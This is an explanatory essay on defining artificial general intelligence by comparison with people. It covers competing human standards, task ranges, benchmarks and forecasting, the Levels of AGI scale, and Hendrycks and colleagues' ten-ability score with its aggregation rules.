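# Defining artificial general intelligence by comparison with people, and why the definitions give different arrival dates

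## What it means to define AGI by comparison with people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that meets a stated human standard across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, does one kind of task and cannot transfer its skill to another. Several AI companies say they intend to build AGI, and in 2026 some people claimed it had arrived. But the human standard varies between definitions, so people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Forecasters who expect the same technical progress can also give very different dates for AGI.

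A typical definition of AGI is a system that performs a broad range of tasks consistently and without help, at the level of an educated young adult, and that people can trust to act alone. This definition has five conditions, and vagueness about each one causes a different problem.

- The human standard is the person or group whose performance the system must match. Without one, a reader who pictures an average office worker and a reader who pictures a leading physicist will draw opposite conclusions from the same test score.
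- The task range is the set of tasks over which the comparison runs. If nobody fixes it in advance, a developer can pick the tasks after seeing which ones the system does well.
- Reliability is the share of attempts at a task in which the system succeeds. "Can do it" might otherwise mean that it did it once, on the eleventh try.
- Help covers whatever people contribute during the task. A vague rule here gives the system credit for work that a person did by correcting its course halfway through.
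- Trust, in the sense that matters for a definition, is warranted trust: trust that the evidence about the system's ability and conduct justifies. Drop this condition and a system can pass although nobody should leave it alone with a company's bank account.

The last three get less attention than the first two, although researchers who try to measure AGI run into them quickly. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, that a system can produce very different results when it repeats the same task, especially a complex one with many steps. Help is also hard to account for, because a modern system is a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act, and a better harness raises the score. The researchers compare crediting the model with that gain to concluding that a person becomes more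 intelligent when given a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. On trust, they distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, for example how readily it takes risks, and they do not attempt a full account of such tendencies.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, used the term first, in a paper about arms races. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, feared a military machine that could run itself, since tired and reluctant people had always limited the pace of weapons production. He meant by AGI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to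 be conscious or built like a brain. What counted was whether they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. (Burnell and colleagues quote this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound broader than it was.)

The term came into common use through a separate coinage. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought this title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date Legg's suggestion to 2001, while *agi (disambiguation)*, a newsletter essay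 on the history of these definitions, dates it to 2002.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that researchers adopted the word "general" out of frustration with projects like Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" aimed at everyone whose work was narrower.

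The book's own definition called for some self-understanding and self-control, an ability to solve varied complex problems, and an ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. It doesn't mention people, so it sets no level to reach, such as how much self-understanding is enough. Goertzel and eleven others later faced this problem when they tried to draw up a roadmap for the field. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), they judged that human intelligence was too uneven for anyone to build a fine-grained measure of AGI, and that "a pragmatic, high-level goal is the best we can agree upon". They took that goal from Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research.

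In 2005, Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the key passage: "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines perform acceptably. Nilsson meant actual occupations. His *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008) gives a sample list he showed to students, drawn from a register of more than 1,500 jobs, which includes computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He answered colleagues who might find the test far too hard by pointing out that humans do all of those things. He did relax the test by requiring only that people be able to automate the jobs, not that machines have already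 taken them over, since many current jobs will vanish anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

OpenAI's 2018 charter uses a standard similar to Nilsson's, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nilsson required acceptable performance, while the charter requires the system to outperform people. The charter also requires autonomy, and it covers only "most" of the work, without specifying whether to measure that by jobs, hours or wages. *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), restates the promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity but doesn't define AGI.

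METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a narrower definition. Its short survey of the definitions in use, *AGI*, adopts a working definition of AGI as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including months-long projects. This excludes Nilsson's dishwasher, whose work is physical. According to Mitchell, researchers dropped physical tasks from the definition once they saw that machines would go on struggling to handle objects, and AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

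The table below compares these definitions on the five conditions.

| Definition | Human standard | Task range | Reliability | Help | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | "the human brain" | nearly all industrial and military operations that need a human mind | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Nilsson, 2005 | people who ordinarily do the job | paid jobs, physical ones included | "acceptably" | not stated | not stated |
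| OpenAI, 2018 | "humans" | most economically valuable work | not stated | "highly autonomous" | not stated |
| METR, working definition | experts | the vast majority of non-physical work | not stated | implied by "automates" | not stated |

The trust column is empty, and the reliability column contains only one adverb. A definition of what a system is might reasonably omit trust, because whether people let the system work unsupervised depends partly on the people. But the economic and military consequences that made Gubrud and Nilsson care about the subject follow only if someone does let it work unsupervised.

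### Abilities, paid work and learning

Definitions of AGI also differ in what they measure in the first place. Most fall into one of three families.

Burnell and colleagues are among those who compare abilities. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and ask what percentage of a sample of adults the system outperforms on each. They argue that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will probably fail at some real-world task that most people can manage. This approach needs a defensible list of abilities, which psychologists have long disagreed about. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", and that abilities can work against each other, as in young children, who learn fast and flexibly but for the same reason plan badly.

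Nilsson, OpenAI and METR use paid work as the comparison instead, so they don't need a theory of intelligence. Employers also already have ways to tell whether someone has done a job properly. The weakness is that a fixed list of jobs describes the economy only at the time the list was made.

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, thinks both approaches measure the wrong thing. He defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a ...", as quoted in *agi (disambiguation)*. The measure takes into account what was built into the system, how much experience it needed, and how different the new task was from earlier ones. If two systems reach the same skill, and one needs a thousandth of the practice, that one is more intelligent. Chollet argues that memorisation can be enough to automate ordinary tasks, so a system's record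 at work is poor evidence of intelligence. His version uses people as the comparison, since he designs his puzzles to be easy for humans and hard for computers.

The same system can rate very differently under different families of definitions. Suppose a company records people at work in every occupation on Nilsson's register and trains a system on the recordings until it does 90% of the jobs acceptably, so it scores 90% on the employment test. If it also does those jobs better than people do, and without supervision, it very likely meets OpenAI's definition too. Then a customer invents a new job, with its own rules and software. A new employee learns it from a coworker in a week, but the system cannot do it until the company has collected several thousand more recordings and trained it again. By Chollet's measure, the system has shown little intelligence at any point, because it needed a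 huge amount of experience to learn each skill. On a test of separate abilities, it might beat most adults at reasoning and recall but fall below the median at learning, and whether it passes depends on how the scores are combined.

In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, described a cruder version of this system. Its imagined "Kludge AI" combined the best narrow programs of the day, and would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most. MIRI pointed out that individual humans also have a few strengths and many weaknesses, but it did not count the Kludge AI as AGI because the system would not necessarily be able to transfer what it had learned in one domain to another. The system trained on recordings has far fewer gaps but the same defect. People who care about AGI because of its effect on wages will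 say that the defect hardly matters at 90% coverage, though those who want to know whether the system could cope with a problem nobody has recorded will consider it decisive.

Nilsson's test measures employment, but he also cared about how systems came to do the jobs. He argued against reaching the goal with special-purpose systems and wanted general-purpose ones that people could teach any of thousands of jobs. A system can do well on his test without learning jobs this way.

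### From a sentence to a test

To make a vague definition testable, someone has to replace each general word with something an outsider can check. For the employment test, MIRI suggested agreeing on a list of economically important jobs, choosing a vocational exam for each (for a lorry driver, the written and road tests for the American commercial licence), and giving the exams to the machine. Somebody must still choose the pass mark, the number of attempts and the share of exams the machine must pass. The procedure also unintentionally changes the human standard, because no single person could pass a long list of such exams, so the machine is compared with a whole workforce of specialists. MIRI admitted that this was a bit "unfair" but thought an AGI could make up for it by training itself much faster than people can.

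A benchmark is a reusable test of this sort, with a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. It lets researchers compare systems with one another, and with people if people have taken it too. Burnell and colleagues want a large sample of people to do the tasks with the same instructions and access to tools as the systems. They also want the tasks kept private, because a system that repeats answers it saw in training hasn't shown that it can do the tasks, and they want an independent party to audit the tasks and results.

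Even a well-run benchmark is a stand-in for what people care about, and AI researchers have picked bad stand-ins before. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated "to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Deep Blue later won at chess but could do nothing else. Mitchell sees the same risk in giving machines the bar exam, because a person who passes it can usually do a range of other things, while a machine with the same score may not be able to. Profit is another stand-in. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defines AGI as reached when OpenAI has systems that can earn $100 billion in profits. Accountants can verify that figure, but a company could in principle earn it from a product that does one thing extremely well.

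Forecasters must write their test before the event, and others will hold them to it. A forecasting question therefore comes with resolution criteria, which set out what the system must do for the question to count as answered, what evidence is needed, and who judges. The Loebner Prize, a competition based on the Turing test, illustrates such criteria. Its top award of $100,000 was to go to a program that fooled half the judges in a 30-minute conversation that included sound and images. These thresholds were arbitrary, but people who disagreed about what intelligence is could still agree on whether a program had won. However, the organisers put off fixing the exact conditions until a program had won a lesser prize, so anyone who bet on the top award before then was betting partly on what rules the organisers would write.

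Forecasters usually say when an event might happen by giving probabilities for different dates. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening within five years, 50% within twelve and 70% within thirty. Her median forecast is twelve years, because she thinks the event is as likely to happen within that time as it is to happen later or never. She also sees a 30% chance that it will take more than thirty years or never happen, which is easy to miss if the median is misread as the date on which she expects the event. Surveys and forecasting platforms pool many such forecasts and report a median for the group.

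Adding a condition to a definition's resolution criteria, such as a reliability threshold or a trust requirement, can delay its arrival date or leave it unchanged, but cannot make it earlier. Any system that meets the stricter criteria also meets the original ones, so a consistent forecaster cannot give the stricter definition an earlier median. No such rule orders the three families. The system trained on recordings of every job might arrive before a machine that learns as efficiently as a person, or long after it.

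## Which human sets the standard

People differ so much in ability that "human level" could mean very different things. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google all define AGI by comparison with human performance without specifying whose. The standard could be the best human at each task, a person picked at random, or the average of everyone alive.

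The main candidates, from the easiest to match to the hardest, are:

1. an unskilled adult, who attempts the task without having learned it
2. the average adult, meaning the median of all adults, whether or not they have learned the task
3. an educated young adult, who has a general schooling but little specialised experience
4. the median skilled worker, meaning the median of the people who have learned the task
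5. a top expert in the field
6. the best human at each task, who is a different person for each one

These standards are far apart only for work that takes a long time to learn. Nearly every adult can read a bus timetable, so the first four standards are effectively the same for that task. If the task is drafting a will, the average adult would do little better than the unskilled one, an educated young adult would at least find a template and follow it, and the median skilled worker is a solicitor with years of practice.

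On a fixed set of tasks, AI cannot meet a stricter human standard before it meets a looser one. Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, puts a 50% chance on "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*. He defines this as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after that.

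### The performance levels in "Levels of AGI"

Legg also co-wrote *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that grades systems in numbered levels by how well they perform compared with people. Below the five levels in the table is Level 0, for things that involve no AI, such as calculator software.

| Level | Performance | What the researchers match to it |
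|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | the claim, made by two AI researchers in 2023, that language models were already AGI |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg's older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | – |
| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | OpenAI's charter definition |
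| 5, Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | artificial superintelligence |

In "Levels of AGI", a general system has a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. The paper rated the language models of September 2023 Emerging overall because they did Competent work in short essays and simple coding but only Emerging work on most other tasks. It grades autonomy on a separate scale, so a high level does not imply that the system should work alone.

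The word "skilled" can matter more than the percentile. Above the Emerging level, "Levels of AGI" compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. A Competent system must reach at least the median of the skilled group. Suppose 2% of adults can interpret an electrocardiogram, and everyone else does worse than all of them. A system at the median of that 2% outperforms 99% of all adults, because it beats half of the skilled group and the other 98%. For a skill that 90% of adults have, a system at the median outperforms only 55% of all adults. In general, under the same assumption, if a share *s* of adults have the skill, a system at percentile *p* among them (written as a fraction) outperforms 1 − *s*(1 − *p*) of all adults.

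The place of OpenAI's charter in the table is also debatable, because the charter doesn't specify a percentile. Morris and colleagues match its phrase "outperform humans" to the 99th percentile, but someone who reads the phrase as "do better than the typical worker" would put the charter two levels lower.

### What "educated" and "young adult" add

The third rung has become a popular standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a system to be at least as versatile and proficient in cognitive work as a "well-educated adult", and measures this with a ten-part score.

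"Educated" means that the person has had a general schooling and can read a long document, write a clear one, do arithmetic and follow written instructions. It excludes people who would do badly mainly because nobody taught them, but it doesn't specify how much schooling is needed. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. They want to sample widely, but they also want to know how systems would cope with real situations, and people usually develop the abilities needed in those situations through formal education.

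In 2022, 9% of Americans aged 25 and over had no high-school diploma, 37% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 14% had an advanced degree, according to US Census Bureau figures reproduced in *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024). The standard of Burnell and colleagues would therefore include about 91% of these adults, and a standard of "college graduate" would include 37%. If test scores followed schooling perfectly, the median adult with at least a diploma would be at about the 55th percentile of the whole group, the median college graduate at about the 82nd, and the median holder of an advanced degree at the 93rd. Real scores follow schooling much more loosely, so the true differences are smaller. Even so, "educated" can set a standard close to the average adult or considerably higher, and "well-educated" is more likely to set the higher one.

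"Young" limits how much specialised experience the person can have. A 22-year-old graduate may know some law, but she hasn't spent fifteen years on corporate tax, so a system can match her without expertise in that field. A "well-educated adult" of unspecified age might be a tax lawyer with that much experience. The sample that Burnell and colleagues propose would cover adults of every age.

Choosing a young graduate as the standard also includes the ability to be trained, which is most of the reason employers hire people with no experience. A system that knows everything the graduate knows today but cannot learn a new job lacks what makes her useful. Goertzel's "robot college student test" is built around this ability. According to MIRI, a robot passes if it can enrol at a human university, take classes in the same way as the other students, and get its degree. A system that arrived with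 the whole syllabus memorised could pass the exams without showing that it can learn from the classes.

### Hard cases for the standard

A system can easily match the average adult at tasks most adults have never learned. Most people cannot translate an Estonian contract, so a system that gets a few words right is already above the median. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the system only with people who have the skill, but this turns the test into one of professional translation. The educated young adult can't read Estonian either, but she can learn it over several years, so the fair test of a system at her level is whether it could learn Estonian from similar lessons.

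Most people fail at some other tasks. Suppose only 30% of adults can solve a certain logic puzzle. The median adult fails it, so a system that fails every time has matched the median adult. A test of a hundred such puzzles is more informative, because people's scores will vary. But if the median score is 30, a "human-level" system still gets most of the puzzles wrong, so the median is a poor pass mark for a machine even though it is a sensible description of people. Nobody would want to rely on such a system for that kind of problem.

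A job that takes a month to learn is harder to classify. An educated young adult who joins an insurance company can't process a claim on her first day, but she can after a month of learning the firm's software and rules. Commenters discussed cases like this under *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a July 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. One noted that most people don't know the rules of chess, yet we would expect an AGI to play at a rating of about 1000, roughly the level of a casual player, and suggested using the median human after one month of training as the standard for every computer task. Someone replied that the system might need the same training, since it could not know an organisation's secret procedures in advance.

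That seems right, but "the same training" is hard to define. A system can read the manual in seconds but might then need ten thousand worked examples where the trainee needed five. If the developer may supply them all, a system that learns very inefficiently passes. If the developer may supply only what the trainee got, the standard becomes partly a test of learning, which is close to what Chollet wants to measure. Under either rule, a month of training brings the educated young adult close to the median skilled worker in simple office jobs but leaves her far below in patent law or surgery.

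### Definitions that exclude most humans

The LessWrong post itself is an argument against the top of the ladder. It runs roughly as follows:

- People are the standard examples of general intelligence, and almost the only ones.
- A definition of general intelligence should therefore include at least the average human, and arguably most humans.
- Human ability varies enormously, and many things that Einstein could do are beyond nearly everyone else.
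- A definition that requires a system to do anything a human can do on a computer therefore requires the abilities of a genius, and nearly everyone fails it.
- So it is a bad definition of general intelligence.

The post also criticizes people who present AGI as a human-level milestone, then call it very distant because current systems fall short of a threshold that almost no human meets. The author thinks this could leave the public badly misinformed about how fast AI is improving, and would rather have several lower milestones. "Baby AGI" would solve new problems at a level well within the human range, "weak AGI" would reason as well as people but might lack things like long-term memory, and "strong AGI" would do everything the average person can do on a computer. In July 2025 the author thought that the first clearly existed and the second was almost here. For a system that matches the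 smartest humans at everything, the author would keep the existing term "superintelligence".

One commenter replied that a definition of AGI that includes most humans is a bad one, because everything interesting humanity does is done by people who can do what most people cannot. The commenter argued that a system as able as the average person has little to do with the dangers that made people worry about AGI, and that people who have read for years that AGI might kill everyone will assume the word refers to something that could. A defender of the post answered that the well-known warnings are about superintelligence. Nick Bostrom's book on the subject is titled *Superintelligence*, and the scenario *AI 2027* attributes extinction specifically to superintelligence.

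Both sides have a point, because they use the word for different purposes. If AGI is the artificial version of a property that people have, it would be strange for most people to lack it. If it is the name of a threshold after which the world changes, the standard depends on where the changes start. The commenter is probably right that new physics needs someone exceptional. But most wages go to people doing unexceptional work, so cheap machines at the level of an average worker could change the labour market.

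The post's second premise is also harder to satisfy than it looks, because even the average adult is a composite. If scores on the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues measure were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Scores on mental tests tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher. But even if the scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten. A system that did everything the average person can do on a computer, the post's "strong AGI", could probably do more than most individual people can.

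The most demanding standard combines the abilities of many people, and no single person has them all. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* reports that he has proposed an "Einstein test", in which a system is trained only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The test is clear, but only Einstein has passed it. Even he would not meet a standard that required everything any human can do, since he did not compose symphonies as Beethoven did.

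The physicist Anthony Aguirre uses the demanding definition and accepts this consequence. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he reserves "full" AGI for systems that do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and says plainly that no human has this kind of intelligence. A large group of top experts would have it, if someone could combine them into one mind. He avoids the post's complaint by naming the lower rungs as well. A "human-competitive" system works at the level of a typical person, and people experience it as a smart but limited temp who makes them more productive. An "expert-competitive" system does most tasks at an expert's level, including technical work that others can count on, and only rarely makes dumb mistakes. (Even here the rungs slip a little. Aguirre first describes human-competitive systems as performing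 like a typical professional, and later as performing at "average human level".)

Because "AGI" covers all of these standards, people accuse each other of redefining it to be easier or harder to reach. Legg wrote online that by AGI he means better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that humans can typically do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objected in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that this was a subtle redefinition, easier to meet than the one the two of them had discussed publicly the year before. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester makes the opposite complaint about Marcus, saying that he helped develop a definition of AGI but then turned to a list of ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence.

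### Objections to "human level"

Some critics think no human standard will work. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human" is not a well-defined point of comparison. People differ in individual ability, culture, upbringing, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks, method of combining abilities, or limit on time and equipment that would reduce them to a single reference. The paper adds that even with a fixed baseline, people are not general in any formal sense. They fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines, and they understand what a speaker implies only because they have spent their lives around other speakers. It concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a "sociological comparison" and cannot serve as a theoretical definition.

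Majumdar would define AGI with a formula instead of a comparison with people. Anyone claiming that a system is AGI would have to state a family of tasks, how likely each task is to come up, how performance is scored, and what resources the system may use. The system's generality is then its average score on tasks drawn at random from that family. This is clearer, but the definition also needs threshold scores, which the mathematics doesn't supply. A comparison with people can help here. If the median nurse scores 0.7, that is a much better reason than most for setting the threshold there rather than at 0.6. People who worry about their jobs also want to know whether a machine can do what humans do, whether or not humans are general in the mathematical sense.

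Another objection is that choosing a standard is a value judgement that looks like a technical one. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) describe intelligence as a "thick" concept, meaning that people who call behaviour intelligent are both describing it and approving of it, as they are when they call it healthy. Whoever defines intelligence therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having. A definition that prizes being good at everything, for instance, ignores the diversity of human abilities, since many people are not all-rounders. They apply this argument to "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues offer as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. The best scale for one purpose may not be the best for another, and choosing a scale for risk means deciding which risks matter most.

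Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard such judgements as a flaw, but they want people to make them openly and to include those affected. The ladder shows why this is reasonable. A government planning for unemployment has reason to watch for AI that matches the median skilled worker, while one worried about new weapons has reason to watch for AI that matches the top expert. Neither standard is more correct, and a system could meet the first standard years before the second.

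Testing a reference sample of people addresses part of Majumdar's objection. If several thousand people with known schooling do the same tasks under the same conditions as the system, "human level" becomes a set of scores that anyone can check. ARC Prize, which runs Chollet's puzzle tests, already works like this. In ARC-AGI-3, people and systems work out unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions, and ARC Prize compares how many actions each takes. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human. Whether the people in the sample had specialised training matters less because the puzzles are new to everyone.

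But a sample leaves several choices open. "Demographically representative" could refer to one country or to the whole world. Scores also depend on how people respond to being tested. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note the long-standing criticism that intelligence tests are unfair to some groups, including disabled people, whose abilities may show only in their usual surroundings. The percentile a system must reach is also a choice. Burnell and colleagues consider a score below the median on any of their ten faculties a significant weakness. They expect a system above the median on all ten to do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten to match almost anyone in the sample.

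A sample is also a poor guide to the highest levels of ability. In a sample of 1,000 people, the 99th percentile depends on about ten of them, and an ability that one adult in 10,000 has would be missing from about nine out of ten such samples. Requiring the system to beat the best score in the sample would be stricter, but that score depends on who happened to be sampled, and its uncertainty is difficult to quantify, as Burnell and colleagues point out. To compare a system with top experts, researchers have to recruit those experts specifically.

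Definitions of AGI can give opposite verdicts even with the same clear human standard, because they disagree about what a system must do better than a person. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judged it under five families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on graded levels of capability, profiles of mental abilities and efficiency at learning. He left the economic definitions undecided for lack of evidence that the systems had replaced workers. He chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, so another judge might reach different verdicts on some of them.

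## Which tasks count, and how the scores are combined

Anyone who defines AGI by a human standard must also decide which tasks count and how to judge a system that exceeds the standard on some tasks and falls short on others. *A Definition of AGI*, which uses the standard of a well-educated adult, covers both decisions in detail. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published it in October 2025 with 32 co-authors, including Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who has written extensively on the structure of human intelligence. They revised it that December. It scores a system from 0% to 100%, where 100% means that the system is AGI.

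### The ten abilities and their scores

The list of tasks comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, especially similar ones. Factor analysis is a statistical method used to look for a small number of underlying abilities that could explain this pattern, and CHC theory combines the results of more than a century of such analyses. It arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a short list. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing. The top layer is general intelligence, which represents the tendency of people who are strong in one ability to be strong in the others. By the 2000s, almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time followed the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

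Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory, split each into narrower ones, and gave each of the ten a weight of 10%. They then scored two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). The table gives each model's points out of ten for each ability, with one example of what the tests require.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than a loaf of bread | 8 | 9 |
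| Reading and writing | find the typing errors planted in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a competition problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out a hidden rule for sorting cards from feedback on each attempt | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | answer questions about a film after watching it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | repeat a limerick after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
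| Long-term memory retrieval | list as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | pick out the flat pattern that will not fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | say whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 has an uneven, or "jagged", profile, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. In the storage tests, the tester gives the system something to remember, such as a phone number, a story or a rule for formatting spreadsheets. The tester then asks about it in a new session, after the system has gone through two days' or a week's worth of other material, with external tools switched off throughout. Neither model scored any points on these tests. Both also scored zero out of four for avoiding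 hallucinations, which are false answers made up by a model and presented as fact.

The pass marks in the tests correspond to different levels of human ability. To earn a point for listing uses of a pencil, the system must do as well as a typical well-educated adult. In science, it earns full marks with the top grade in two of three Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for college credit. That grade often puts a pupil at about the 80th percentile or better of those who sit the exam. Full marks on Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles, require the 90th percentile. In one storage test, the system must recall at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words after 48 hours. Most well-educated adults would probably fail that unless warned to rehearse. Three points depend on generating images and short videos, which no adult can do without tools. The researchers admit that this isn't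 a direct analogue of a human ability, and include it as a proxy for imagination.

A person who scored 100% would therefore be unusual. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They describe the full score as that of a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered everything tested, and say that by "well-educated" they don't mean having a college degree. Their working standard is thus somewhat higher than the phrase in their definition suggests. We can't tell how much higher without the scores of real graduates, and Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind complain that existing attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with people.

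### Scoring by hand

The definition describes tasks and gives examples, and people grade the systems themselves. Where the researchers name an existing benchmark, they usually treat a good score as necessary but not sufficient, because companies sometimes train their models on questions very similar to the test. Graders should rephrase the questions or write new ones. This makes the definition harder to game than a fixed set of questions, and it lets graders switch to better tests as they appear.

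The drawback is that two honest graders can arrive at different totals, as the researchers acknowledge. Their own total for GPT-5 moved from 58% in the first version to 57% in the revision. One point hardly matters, but some of the steps between scores are larger. For example, a model earns four points for avoiding hallucinations only if its error rate is below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model that makes up 6% of its answers would lose the same four points as one that makes up 60%. So a zero in the detailed results can mean anything from no ability at all to a near miss.

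In August 2026 the project's page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the scores also don't describe the systems of late 2026. The 57% is best read as an example of how the method works and a record of what one model from 2025 could do. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, because systems would have to overcome several separate obstacles, including hallucinations and the inability to keep learning.

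### What the list leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills such as movement and touch, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and motors. They also leave out the specialist know-how that employers pay for, and test only abilities that well-educated people commonly have. A system could therefore score 100% without physical skills or specialist know-how, and they don't claim that the score predicts automation or any other economic effect.

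A system could therefore score 100% and be unable to do most of the jobs on Nilsson's list. It could not wash dishes, and it might know no more about patent law than any other well-read adult. It could also be too expensive to employ. A system with a low score might still be very profitable, as the iPhone has been without being intelligent. The researchers use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks. Their narrower definition of AGI is easier to test than one based on jobs, but the score alone cannot be used to judge the effect on unemployment.

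### Averages and minimums

An aggregation rule combines the separate scores into one verdict. Adding ten scores with equal weights is equivalent to averaging them. A point in mathematics then counts as much as a point in memory, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in the other.

*A Definition of AGI* makes a good argument against relying on the total score alone. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits the power of the whole. They warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of "amnesia" that severely limited it. Developers can also use a strength to cover a weakness, which the paper calls a capability contortion. For example, they can give a model that cannot store memories a very long text containing everything that has happened so far. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this expensive and think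 it breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to change the rule itself. He uses a family of averages called generalised means. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, written as fractions, the mean with exponent *p* is

M(*p*) = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

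At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At *p* = 0 the formula is replaced by its limit, the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. As *p* goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

GPT-5's ten scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Their average is 57%, but their geometric mean and minimum are both 0 because one score is 0. The same published results therefore put GPT-5 57% or 0% of the way to AGI, depending on how the scores are combined.

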